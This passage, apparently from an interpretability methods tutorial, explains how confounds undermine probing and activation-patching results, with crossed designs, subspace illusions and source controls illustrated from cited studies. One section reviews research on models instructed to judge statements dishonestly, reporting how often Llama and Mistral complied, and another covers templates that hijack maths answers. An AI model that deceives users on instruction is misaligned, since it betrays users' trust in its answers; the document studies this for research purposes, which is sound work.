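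The rewrites also differ in ways other than the intended features. In one example, the women-associated request for a sailing instructor's cover letter has 64 words and the men-associated one has 18. People rated the women-associated rewrites less realistic, averaging 3.35 out of 5 against 4.33. Another men-associated rewrite mentions a problem with a homework grade but no longer asks for help with the email. Any of these differences could contribute to the probe's accuracy, the patching effect or the plainer responses.

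None of this makes the behavioural finding wrong. In a separate check, a majority of raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites preserved the original task, and the differences in readability appeared in several models. But the probes and patches don't establish that the model associates the phrasing with gender, or that the features linked to women cause the plainer responses. Rewrites of equal length that change one feature at a time would better support these claims.

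### Honest and dishonest instructions

Differences in wording are even harder to avoid when the experiment varies an instruction. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements as true or false. One prompt described the model as honest and told it to be truthful and assess the statement correctly. Another described it as dishonest and told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. A neutral prompt left these descriptions out.

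A text classifier could separate the honest and dishonest prompts perfectly by looking for the word "dishonest". Long and colleagues trained their probes under one instruction at a time to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", so the instruction was the same for both classes and could not be a confound. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B.

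The wording matters more in Long and colleagues' other analysis. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to compare the average features under each pair of instructions. In Llama, the average features for the honest and dishonest conditions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. Those for the honest and neutral conditions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers interpret the divergence as a sign of instructed deception.

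As a control, the neutral prompt rules out the idea that any change in wording causes a shift of this size. But only the dishonest prompt mentions deception and asks for the wrong answer, so the shift could reflect the meaning of words such as "dishonest", the instruction to reverse the answer, or an intention to deceive.

We can't distinguish between these possibilities by the depth of the shift. Long and colleagues measured activations at the token just before the response, and that token may well be the same under every instruction. A difference in wording alone could therefore produce a shift that appears only in later layers.

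A model's answers can show whether it followed the dishonest instruction. Under that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 10% of simple affirmative statements correctly, down from 97% with the neutral prompt, so it usually complied, though it still answered 31% of number comparisons correctly. Mistral-7B answered 92% of the simple statements correctly, so it mostly ignored the instruction, yet a probe distinguishing honest from dishonest prompts could still have scored 100% on its activations. Comparing cases where a model complied with cases where it did not, all under the same dishonest instruction, would hold the instruction's wording constant. The two groups should also contain equally difficult statements, since models may comply more often when the answer is obvious.

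### A debiasing test that needed only the tokens

Tests of interpretability methods can have the same weakness as the datasets. In one well-known test, a probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, has to distinguish nurses from professors using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Gender perfectly predicts profession in the training data, so the probe learns to rely on gender and is only 63% accurate on test data where the two are unrelated. A probe trained on unbiased data reaches 93%. SHIFT, a method that removes features a person has judged irrelevant to the task, also reaches 93% when followed by further training.

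Much simpler changes work almost as well. Without further training, removing all 55 features selected by SHIFT gave an accuracy of 88.5%, and removing just the 10 directly after the embedding layer gave 85.6%. Removing the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy for the worst-classified combination of gender and profession was only 58.5%, compared with 72.3% when the 10 early features were removed. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, instead of removing features, raised a new probe's accuracy to 93.7%. In another model, a probe trained on the embeddings of the edited texts reached 92.7%.

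SHIFT may still be a good method, but this test can't show that it removes anything more abstract than gendered words. Similarly, a check for confounds in patching datasets may catch differences in pronouns but miss differences in plausibility or ambiguity, so researchers should test it on a known confound that is absent at layer 0.

### From curve shape to conclusion

The table applies when the folds are balanced, both members of each pair are in the same fold, and there are enough held-out pairs to make the differences between layers meaningful. Even its strongest conclusion is about what a probe can decode, which may differ from what the model uses.

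| Depth curve | Permissible conclusion |
|---|---|
| Near 100% from layer 0 onwards | The tokens alone separate the classes. The curve can't show where the model computes the target. Unless the target is itself a matter of wording, treat the dataset as confounded until a test on disagreeing prompts suggests otherwise. |
| Above chance at layer 0, then higher | Tokens account for part of the accuracy. The later gain may come from the target or from a nuisance variable that depends on context. |
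| Chance at layer 0 for the average and every differing position, high within a few blocks | The model quickly makes some relation between tokens readable. This may be the target or a simple shortcut, such as a parity check. |
| Chance at layer 0 for a shared final token, high at layer 1 | Information from earlier tokens has reached the end of the prompt. This is compatible with a confound in a single word, so probe the other positions too. |
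| Chance in the early layers, then a gradual rise | The difference probably depends on context. It may be the target, but it may also be plausibility, syntax or ambiguity. |
| Several separate peaks | The probe may be using different properties at different depths. The highest peak does not identify the one layer where the model represents the target. |
| Chance at every layer | This probe found no usable difference at these positions. Other positions or a nonlinear classifier might still reveal one. |

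## Whether information a probe can read is used by the model

The main objection to probing as a check for confounds is that a model may represent a property without using it, so high probe accuracy alone can't invalidate a patching result. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, a probe at a middle layer might read parity perfectly. But if nothing later in the model uses parity, copying it from one run to another can't change the answer. The nuisance part N and the interaction I would then both be zero, and the whole patching effect would come from truth.

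The arithmetic prompts include a clear example of information the model doesn't use. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the final position, so a patch at the printed answer gives a recovery of 0, even if a probe at that position can separate true statements from false ones.

An activation can also affect the model's output when a probe detects nothing in it. In the balanced dataset, a probe on the printed answer scores 50% at layer 0, yet patching there gives a recovery of 1. The probe can only detect a difference that is consistent across pairs, whereas patching compares each prompt only with its own partner.

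Both mismatches follow from the design of the model and the dataset. Experiments on trained networks show similar mismatches at layers where the outcome is not known in advance.

### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into a grid of squares and processes each square as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the network normally uses it to classify the image. They trained a 12-layer model to count from one to ten black shapes, using 1,000 artificial images, and it reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

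In their main example, the clean image contains objects A and B, and the corrupted image contains only A. They patched individual tokens between the two runs and separately trained linear probes to predict the number of objects from a single token.

| Token and depth | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying it from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Object B, early layers | Low | Prediction changes from 1 to 2 |
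| Object A, middle layers | Weak, but rising | Prediction changes from 1 to 2 |
| Object tokens, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | Above 90% | Prediction changes from 1 to 2 |

The result for object A in the middle layers is the most surprising, because A looks the same in both images. Its token must have contained some information about the rest of the image, even though the probe could not reliably read the count from it. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

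Part of this mismatch may come from the probing test being harder. The probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, while the patch only had to move the prediction from 1 to 2. A token with a rough signal for "more objects" could pass the patching test and fail the probing test. This explanation fits another of their examples, in which the clean image had three objects and the corrupted one had only a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token in the eighth or ninth layer raised the prediction from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

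The null results also have different causes. Patching object tokens in the final layers has no effect partly because the architecture leaves little or no computation through which they could influence CLS. Huang and Chang suggest that patching CLS in the middle layers has no effect because attention is still writing new information from the object tokens into it, which would override the patched count. They call this explanation preliminary. If it is right, a patch can have no effect at one layer even though the model uses the same kind of information at a later one.

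### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". Each model had two layers, with one attention head per layer. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

The researchers could also compute two related variables exactly: depth, the number of brackets currently open, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. Probes on the main model's residual stream partly predicted both, with correlations of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

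To test whether the model used distance, Sharma and colleagues deleted the part of each activation that lay in the probe's subspace, meaning the set of directions the probe relied on:

h′ = h − Ph

Here P is the matrix that projects an activation h onto the subspace. For comparison, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, out of 64 in total. The table shows how much accuracy fell on brackets at least ten positions from their partners.

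| Dimensions deleted | Probe's distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Deleting a random subspace does damage because it usually overlaps slightly with every direction the model needs. The probe's smallest subspaces seem to have largely avoided those directions. Similarly, deleting the direction for depth had no effect on accuracy in harder versions of the task. In those versions, accuracy fell by 0.967 when Sharma and colleagues stopped the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket, but by only 0.014 when they blocked a random connection.

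The researchers conclude that the models depend on attention to the matching bracket much more than on the directions the probes found. But one of their follow-up tests suggests that those directions help an attention head find the right bracket. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector at one position with the keys at others. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions and by 0.89 with 32.

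The timing of the deletion may explain the conflict. The researchers trained their probes on the output of the final block. If they also deleted the subspace there, as their description suggests, the deletion came after the head had found the matching bracket. They also don't report whether a new probe could predict distance after the deletion, which matters because deleting a probe's directions often leaves the information in place.

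### Why deleting one direction does not test use

Researchers often follow up a successful probe by deleting its direction from the activations and measuring how well the model still performs. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Treating a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the information, or no drop as evidence that it doesn't, assumes that the deletion removed the information. *Refit the Probe* tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations.

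The study used five types of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, combining permutations, and reporting bracket depth. Four training runs for each combination gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, deleting one direction left the accuracy of a new probe within 0.02 of the original. For the transformer that reported bracket depth, the probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion.

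Suppose a model stores a binary variable y twice in a two-number activation, h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Setting that copy to zero leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still in the activation. If the model uses the second copy, its performance doesn't change even though the model depends on y.

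The same problem would affect an attempt to rule out a confound. A researcher might delete a parity direction, find the same patching recovery as before, and conclude that parity was irrelevant. If the model also encodes parity in another direction, it could still be using parity after the deletion, so the result doesn't support that conclusion.

Deleting a direction can also have little effect on performance because it barely changes the activations. In a pretrained Mamba model, which processes text with a running state instead of attention, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction for odd and even than along a random direction. Deleting that direction reduced performance by only 0.02%.

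*Refit the Probe* therefore recommends iterative nullspace projection, an existing method that works as follows:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until a fixed limit.
4. Delete all these directions while the model runs, and compare the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size.

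Deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the models' above-chance accuracy on the bit-string and permutation tasks. Deleting the whole set of directions removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random subspaces of equal size removed at most 3.9%. In larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the bit-string task, deleting the whole set removed an average of 71% for a Pythia model and 89% for Mamba, while deleting random subspaces removed less than 3%. Some information could still be decoded from the larger models in most runs, because the procedure usually reached its limit before the probes fell to chance.

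The tenth combination was a small Mamba network on the bit-string task. In one of its runs, deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514 (chance is 0.5) but did not hurt the model's performance. Either the model didn't need the variable at that layer, or it used a nonlinear encoding that the probes could not read.

A difference in task may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Sharma and colleagues. In *Refit the Probe*, deleting 32 directions for bracket depth removed 83% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, but that transformer had to report the depth itself, while the models in the other study had to predict the next bracket. A model is much more likely to depend on a variable it has to output. The large losses in accuracy in *Refit the Probe* are therefore good evidence against single-direction tests, but they don't imply that models generally use whatever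 a probe can decode, least of all a nuisance variable.

The layer with the best probe accuracy can also differ from the layer where the model is most sensitive. In a 12-layer Pythia model trained to report bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 12 (98.8%), but deleting its direction lowered task accuracy most at layer 8, by 30 percentage points.

Erasing every direction that predicts the label can't separate a target from a confound if the two always coincide. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, "clean" means both true and even, so the erasure can remove truth and parity together.

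### The subspace patching illusion

Instead of deleting a direction, a researcher can patch it, replacing only that part of the activation and leaving the rest alone. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h(patched) = h(corrupted) + (v·h(clean) − v·h(corrupted)) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can give a positive result even when the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation. A positive result therefore doesn't establish that the model normally uses a direction found by a probe, though patching seems a natural way to test this.

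Their example is a network with three neurons that simply returns its input. For an input x, the neurons have the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first also contains x, but it is causally disconnected, meaning that changing it does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

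Suppose the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What we patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons, each separately replaced | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
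| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as patching the third neuron. Along this direction, the clean and corrupted activations differ by 4/√2, and all of that difference comes from the first neuron. The patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), splitting the difference equally between the first two neurons. The second neuron, which is dormant, now has a value of 2, which it never takes in normal operation. Multiplied by its weight of 2, this adds 4 to the output.

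A probe wouldn't expose the problem, because the projection of a normal activation onto this direction is x/√2, from which the probe can read x perfectly. Patching the direction also changes the output as expected, even though the network normally computes its output by another route.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They paired sentences that differed only in which of the two names came first, so the correct answer stayed the same. Patching in the position of the repeated name should make the model wrongly answer with that name. They searched for a direction that would do this using distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace that has a desired effect when patched.

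One search covered the neurons of an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and another covered the residual stream just after that MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the model has no preference, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
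|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lay among these reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, though it should have made no difference if the direction were genuine. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the effect hardly changed after a similar removal, for which the researchers used the queries of the name-mover heads to approximate what later components read.

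These figures come from sentences with new names and templates, so the search had not simply overfitted. The pairs differed only in the intended property, so a better set of prompts would not have helped. The illusion is a separate problem from confounding, and a study can have both.

### Whether it is really an illusion

The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two genuine signals that normally cancel, and that patching one direction reveals only one of them. In the three-neuron network, patching (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output from 1 to −3, an effect equal in size and opposite in sign to that of patching (1, 1, 0)/√2.

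Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility unlikely. They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they think it would be strange if all those MLPs contained strong signals that cancelled almost perfectly. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so its existence depends little on what the MLP has learned. Still, they admit that they have no general definition of the true explanation. In their toy network, a different choice of axes makes the suspect direction look like the genuine one.

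Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to this definition of an illusion. They argue that it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The disagreement is mostly about interpretation, and Wu and colleagues credit the original examples with advancing the field. Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

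*MIB* (2025) proposed a benchmark with common standards for methods that locate mechanisms and methods that identify features within activations. Researchers can use it to compare how well methods perform on known tasks, but they still have to decide whether a particular direction is part of the model's usual computation.

The illusion is less of a concern for the patching studies considered so far, because they mostly replace whole activations. A whole-component patch inserts an activation that the model produced on the clean prompt. In the toy network, this sets the dormant neuron to 0, its normal value, so the patch can't activate an unused route inside that component. Patching only one direction creates a mixture, such as (3, 2, 1), that occurs on neither prompt. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every update at a position passes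 through it, and checking how later components use those directions.

Patching a whole component still gives no protection against confounds, because it copies everything in the activation, including parity. It can also underestimate the effect of information that acts jointly at several layers. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) copied activations from the end of an instruction into runs with the same question but no instruction. A linear probe identified the task from these activations with more than 98% accuracy. For many pairs of layers, patching both at once helped the model find the right answer more than the two separate effects added together.

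The size of this interaction is uncertain, partly because Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested it on the ten highest-scoring layer combinations for each task. The interaction is still a reason to be cautious about null results. If a patch that changes only parity has no effect at one layer, parity may still matter in combination with another layer.

### What a probe result warrants

Parity can explain a patching effect only if the copied activation differs with parity and that difference changes the output. A probe can support only the first condition. A probe trained on the confounded dataset's labels doesn't always support even the first, because in a middle layer it might be reading truth instead of parity.

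If a separate probe, trained on statements where parity and truth vary independently, can read parity from the patched activations, then parity rather than truth might explain the patch's effect. The researcher can test this by patching in activations that differ only in parity.

A critic of the study who concludes that parity caused the effect because a probe can read parity makes the same mistake as a researcher who treats a truth probe's high accuracy as proof that the model uses truth. A failed parity probe doesn't rule out parity as the cause either, because the model may encode parity nonlinearly.

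The probe's relevance also depends on whether it reads the vector that the patch replaces. *Refit the Probe* points out that for Pythia models, a common software setting returns the last layer's activations after an extra normalisation step, whereas an intervention on the last block changes them before that step. A probe and a patch that seem to target the same layer can therefore involve different vectors.

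## Control interventions that separate the target from the confound

To find out whether truth or parity changed the model's answer, a researcher needs patches that change only one of them. Truth and parity always change together in the confounded arithmetic dataset, so the researcher has to write new statements, and four are enough to show the design.

| | Even answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
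| True | 36 + 48 = 84 | 36 + 49 = 85 |
| False | 36 + 48 = 86 | 36 + 48 = 85 |

In this layout, which statisticians call a crossed design, two statements in the same row form a nuisance-only pair. For example, "36 + 48 = 84" and "36 + 49 = 85" are both true, but their answers differ in parity. Two statements in the same column form a target-only pair, such as "36 + 48 = 84" and "36 + 48 = 86", which differ in truth but both have even answers. The original confounded pair, "36 + 48 = 84" and "36 + 48 = 85", lies on the diagonal because its statements differ in both truth and parity.

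These pairs still differ in other ways. "36 + 49 = 85" has a different operand from "36 + 48 = 84", so the researcher should average over many such squares with different numbers. It also helps to include pairs such as "36 + 48 = 84" and "36 + 50 = 86", where the numbers change but truth and parity don't.

Parity still reveals the false statement in the odd column of the balanced dataset, but not the one in the even column, because 86 has the right parity for its operands. Replacing "36 + 48 = 85" with "36 + 49 = 87" would give all four statements the right parity and remove this shortcut.

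*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses a similar construction for factual statements. It pairs each true statement with a false one that has the same object but a different subject, so truth changes while the last word stays the same. For example, "Arsenic has the symbol As" could be paired with "Platinum has the symbol As".

### Comparing outputs before patching

The test that takes the least compute is running the model on the nuisance-only pairs without patching and comparing the logit differences. If the logit difference is 3.0 for "36 + 48 = 84" and 3.1 for "36 + 49 = 85", parity has little effect on the model's answers to true statements. If the values are 3.0 and 0.5, parity has a large effect. The false statements need the same comparison, because parity might matter only when the sum is wrong.

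*Compared to What?* (2026) gives a general argument for control interventions. Models may respond to any change in a prompt, including changes that preserve its meaning. If those changes affect the output about as much as a targeted edit, such as swapping a person's gender, the effect of the targeted edit can't be attributed to the target.

Similar outputs on nuisance-only pairs make parity a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out for individual components. Two attention heads might respond to parity in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Patching only one would then produce a parity effect that doesn't appear in the normal outputs.

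### Where to patch

The patch is supposed to change only parity, but patching the printed answer in an early layer would also change whether the statement is true. Suppose the researcher copies the layer 0 vector for "84" from "36 + 48 = 84" into the run on "36 + 49 = 85". Both original statements are true, but the patched run processes "36 + 49 = 84", which is false.

The final position is a better choice because by the middle or late layers its activation may contain the model's judgement of the whole statement. If the model has not reached a judgement by the patched layer, a milder form of the same problem remains. The activation might contain the printed answer from one statement, which later layers compare with the operands from the other. The researcher should therefore repeat the patches at several layers.

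The layer matters when separating the effect of the result from that of the operands, as an experiment on older models shows. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) compared question pairs that had different results with pairs that had different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token had large effects when the result changed, but much smaller ones when only the operands changed. The most influential MLPs were in layers 19 and 20 in the first case and layers 14 to 18 in the second, while the most influential attention layers were roughly the same in both. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention brings the operands to the last token and that the later MLPs add information about the result.

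Part of the drop in the MLP effects may come from their metric. It averages the relative rise in the probability of one prompt's result and the relative fall in the probability of the other's:

effect = ½ [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r is the result for the prompt that supplies the activation, r′ is the result for the prompt that receives it, and P\* is the probability after the patch. Suppose a patch raises P(r) from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers P(r′) from 0.5 to 0.4. The effect is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. If r and r′ are the same number and its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the two terms nearly cancel, and the effect is ½(0.25 − 0.20) = 0.025. The shift between layers is therefore better evidence than the drop in effect size, because it comes from comparing layers within each setting. Stolfo and colleagues report that a metric based on log-probabilities led to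 the same conclusions.

### Why raw changes replace recovery

A model that does the task well gives nearly the same output for both members of a nuisance-only pair, so the denominator of the recovery score is close to zero. If the two logit differences are 3.0 and 3.1, a patch that moves the output by only 0.2 logits has a recovery of 2.

Many studies discard pairs with small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), for instance, kept 229 of 256 pairs on one task. Discarding them makes sense for estimating recovery, but in a set of pairs that differ only in the nuisance variable, it would remove the pairs on which that variable has no effect, so the remaining pairs would exaggerate its importance.

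The simplest solution is to report the change in the logit difference for every kind of pair. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) does this for decisions that depend on a constraint. The patch copies an activation from a prompt that states the constraint explicitly. It counts as specific only if it moves the log-probability gap by more than 1 nat in prompts where the constraint applies, and by no more than 1 nat in either direction in prompts without it. The study fixed this threshold in advance.

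### Dividing an effect between truth and parity

Every patch should go into the same run, so that each starts from the same output. Here that run processes "36 + 48 = 85", a false statement with an odd sum. The researcher replaces its activation at the final position of one middle layer with the activation from each of the other three statements in turn. The effects are invented.

| Source of the activation | What changes | Change in logit difference |
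|---|---|---|
| 36 + 48 = 84 | Truth and parity | 5.0 |
| 36 + 48 = 86 | Parity | 3.5 |
| 36 + 49 = 85 | Truth | 1.5 |

The separate effects add up to 3.5 + 1.5 = 5.0, so the interaction in the earlier decomposition is zero. Parity accounts for 3.5/5.0 = 70% of the effect and truth for 30%. A researcher with only the confounded pair would have attributed the whole effect to truth.

If parity and truth interact, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the joint effect is still 5.0, but parity alone gives 2.0 and truth alone gives 1.0. The remaining 2.0 is the interaction, and parity's share now depends on whether the source is true. Parity contributes 2.0 (40%) when the source is false and 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0 (80%) when it is true. Reporting all three effects is more informative than choosing one of these percentages.

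If parity alone and truth alone each gave 4.0, the interaction would be 5.0 − 8.0 = −3.0. Either property alone would then produce most of the combined effect, perhaps because the output can't rise much further.

The choice of metric can itself create an interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda write that most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and compress them elsewhere. Suppose "True" and "False" are the only possible answers and the unpatched logit difference is −2. With the additive effects in the table, the joint patch raises the probability of "True" from 0.12 to 0.95, while patching parity alone raises it to 0.82 and patching truth alone raises it to 0.38. The separate increases of 0.70 and 0.26 add up to more than the joint increase of 0.83. Measured in probabilities, the effects therefore have an interaction of about −0.12, and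 parity appears to account for 84% of the joint increase.

### A crossed design in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified the name movers in GPT-2 small, includes an experiment of this kind. Earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In "John and Mary … John", their output could carry a token signal ("avoid John") or a position signal ("avoid the first name").

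The researchers separated the signals by patching these heads with their outputs on altered sentences. "Mary and John … John" inverts only the position signal, "Mary and John … Mary" inverts only the token signal, and "John and Mary … Mary" inverts both. They also replaced the names with random ones, which made the token signal irrelevant to the original sentence. The table gives the logit difference in favour of the correct name.

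| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting both signals lowers the logit difference by 6.71. Inverting position alone lowers it by 4.54, and inverting the token signal alone lowers it by 1.78. The remaining 0.39, about 6% of the joint effect, is the interaction. Position accounts for 68% of the joint effect if we invert it first and 73% if we invert it second, so the order makes little difference.

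The researchers summarised the table as 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token. Each signal is 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and the token signal is 0 if random. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. *MIB* repeated the experiment on its own dataset and obtained weights of 2.005 for position and 0.768 for token. Position makes up 70% of the combined weight in the original study and 72% in the repetition.

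*Interpretability in the Wild* also tested a length difference by patching in the heads' activations from sentences with longer openings, keeping the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after, so these heads hardly depended on the name's absolute position in the sentence.

### When the nuisance variable has to change

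A crossed design is impossible if every change to the target also changes the nuisance variable. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, faced this problem with two-step arithmetic. The model had to compute an intermediate value, b, from two digits, then use b to get the answer. With one digit fixed, b can't change unless the other digit does. An activation that seems to contain b may therefore contain only a copy of that other digit.

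Merin patched activations from another problem into Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the equation that defines b, before the model had written anything, then checked whether the model wrote that problem's value of b.

| What Merin replaced | Pairs in which the written b changed |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 96% |
| The directions for the copied digit | 96% |
| The directions for b | 30% |
| The directions for b, without their overlap with the copied digit | 2% |

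Almost all of the 30% disappeared once the patch no longer changed the copied digit. Without this control, the 30% would look like evidence that the model had already computed b.

Removing the overlap can also remove part of the real signal, so a null result needs a positive control. The same method changed b in 61% of pairs when applied one token before the model wrote b, when the model must have had the value. Patching a random subspace there changed b in none. In the null case, the patch kept 75% to 85% of b's directions. In small transformers with a known intermediate value, the method worked reliably when at least 55% remained, though this doesn't guarantee that it would detect a weak signal in Qwen. Merin therefore leaves open whether the model holds b before it starts writing.

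### Source controls

A source control tests whether the patch's effect depends on using the matching clean activation, whereas crossed pairs test which property of that activation matters. The researcher keeps the layer and position but patches in something else, such as random noise or an activation from an unrelated prompt. If the replacement restores the behaviour equally well, the original patch's success is not evidence that the clean activation supplied the missing information.

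Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, built a test around this idea using prompt templates that lead models to wrong numerical answers on maths problems. Tai used only problems that the model solved without the template and got wrong with it, and patched one layer while the model generated its first token. Recovery was the share of problems for which the patch restored the right answer. This matches the usual formula because the selection fixes the clean score at 100% and the corrupted score at 0%.

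1. Select: patch from the matching clean run at many layers, find those with high recovery, and check on held-out problems that they still stand out.
2. Freeze: fix the layer and the number of tokens to patch.
3. Audit: on new problems, compare the matching clean activation with three other sources. These are random noise with the same standard deviation, a vector of zeros, and a clean activation from a different layer.

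Freezing the layer matters because a researcher who chose it again for each source could make almost any source look good.

Tai proves that clean-source results alone can't show whether the source matters. Suppose patching from the clean run restores 45% of the answers. In one possible model, random noise also restores 45%, and in another it restores 10%. Both models produce the same clean-source results, so a rule that uses only those results must classify them the same way and be wrong about one. Guessing at random is wrong half the time. The same argument applies separately to zeros and to other layers as sources, because recovery from some sources doesn't determine recovery from the rest.

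The results below are for two of the templates, labelled A and B here.

| Model and template | Problems | Matching clean run | Random noise | Zeros | Different layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, A | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, B | 100 | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, B | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, A | 22 | 45% | 36–50% | 41% | 14% |

Patching from the clean source restored clearly more answers than patching in noise only for Llama with template A, where the difference was 18 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 28). Even there, noise restored more than half of the answers. With template B, the difference was 2.7 points for Llama (−6.7 to 12.0) and −2 points for Qwen (−15 to 11). The fourth case has too few problems to support a conclusion, and its layer did not pass the selection stage convincingly.

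Noise can't contain the answer to a maths problem, so the patch may instead disrupt whatever process the template started, leaving the model to solve the problem itself. In an earlier test on Qwen with template B, an activation from one fixed problem restored 55% of 31 answers, close to the 61% restored by activations from matching clean runs. Noise restored 39% and zeros 16%. This suggests that a normal problem-solving state can help even if it comes from the wrong problem.

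These results don't show that noise and clean activations are equivalent, because the intervals for template B still allow a clean-source advantage of 11 or 12 points. Tai set a margin of 25 points in advance and labeled a case as having no large clean-source advantage if its interval stayed below that margin. The default settings also allow a wrong label up to 20% of the time. The clean-source advantage for Llama with template A comes from a single random seed.

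### Two studies where the controls had little effect

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a much larger difference between sources. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and patched the activation at its last word, for example from a line ending in "fear" into one ending in "fright". A patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with the patched-in word. On this pair, the success rate peaked at 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B. When they instead patched in zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the rate stayed near zero at every layer, and the upper end of the 95% interval never exceeded 0.17.

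The peaks come from a single pair of prompts, while the controls cover several. Across all five pairs, Qwen's peak was 0.74, still far above the controls. The task also makes this control easier to pass than Tai's, because a disrupted model may solve a maths problem by itself but is unlikely to produce a rhyme for "fear" by accident.

The controls show that the patch carried information specific to the new word, but that information need not be the rhyme. Patching an early layer is nearly the same as replacing "fright" with "fear", and the model can compute the rhyme later. Ma and Rui used near-synonyms such as "dark" and "night", so a difference in meaning is at least a less likely explanation.

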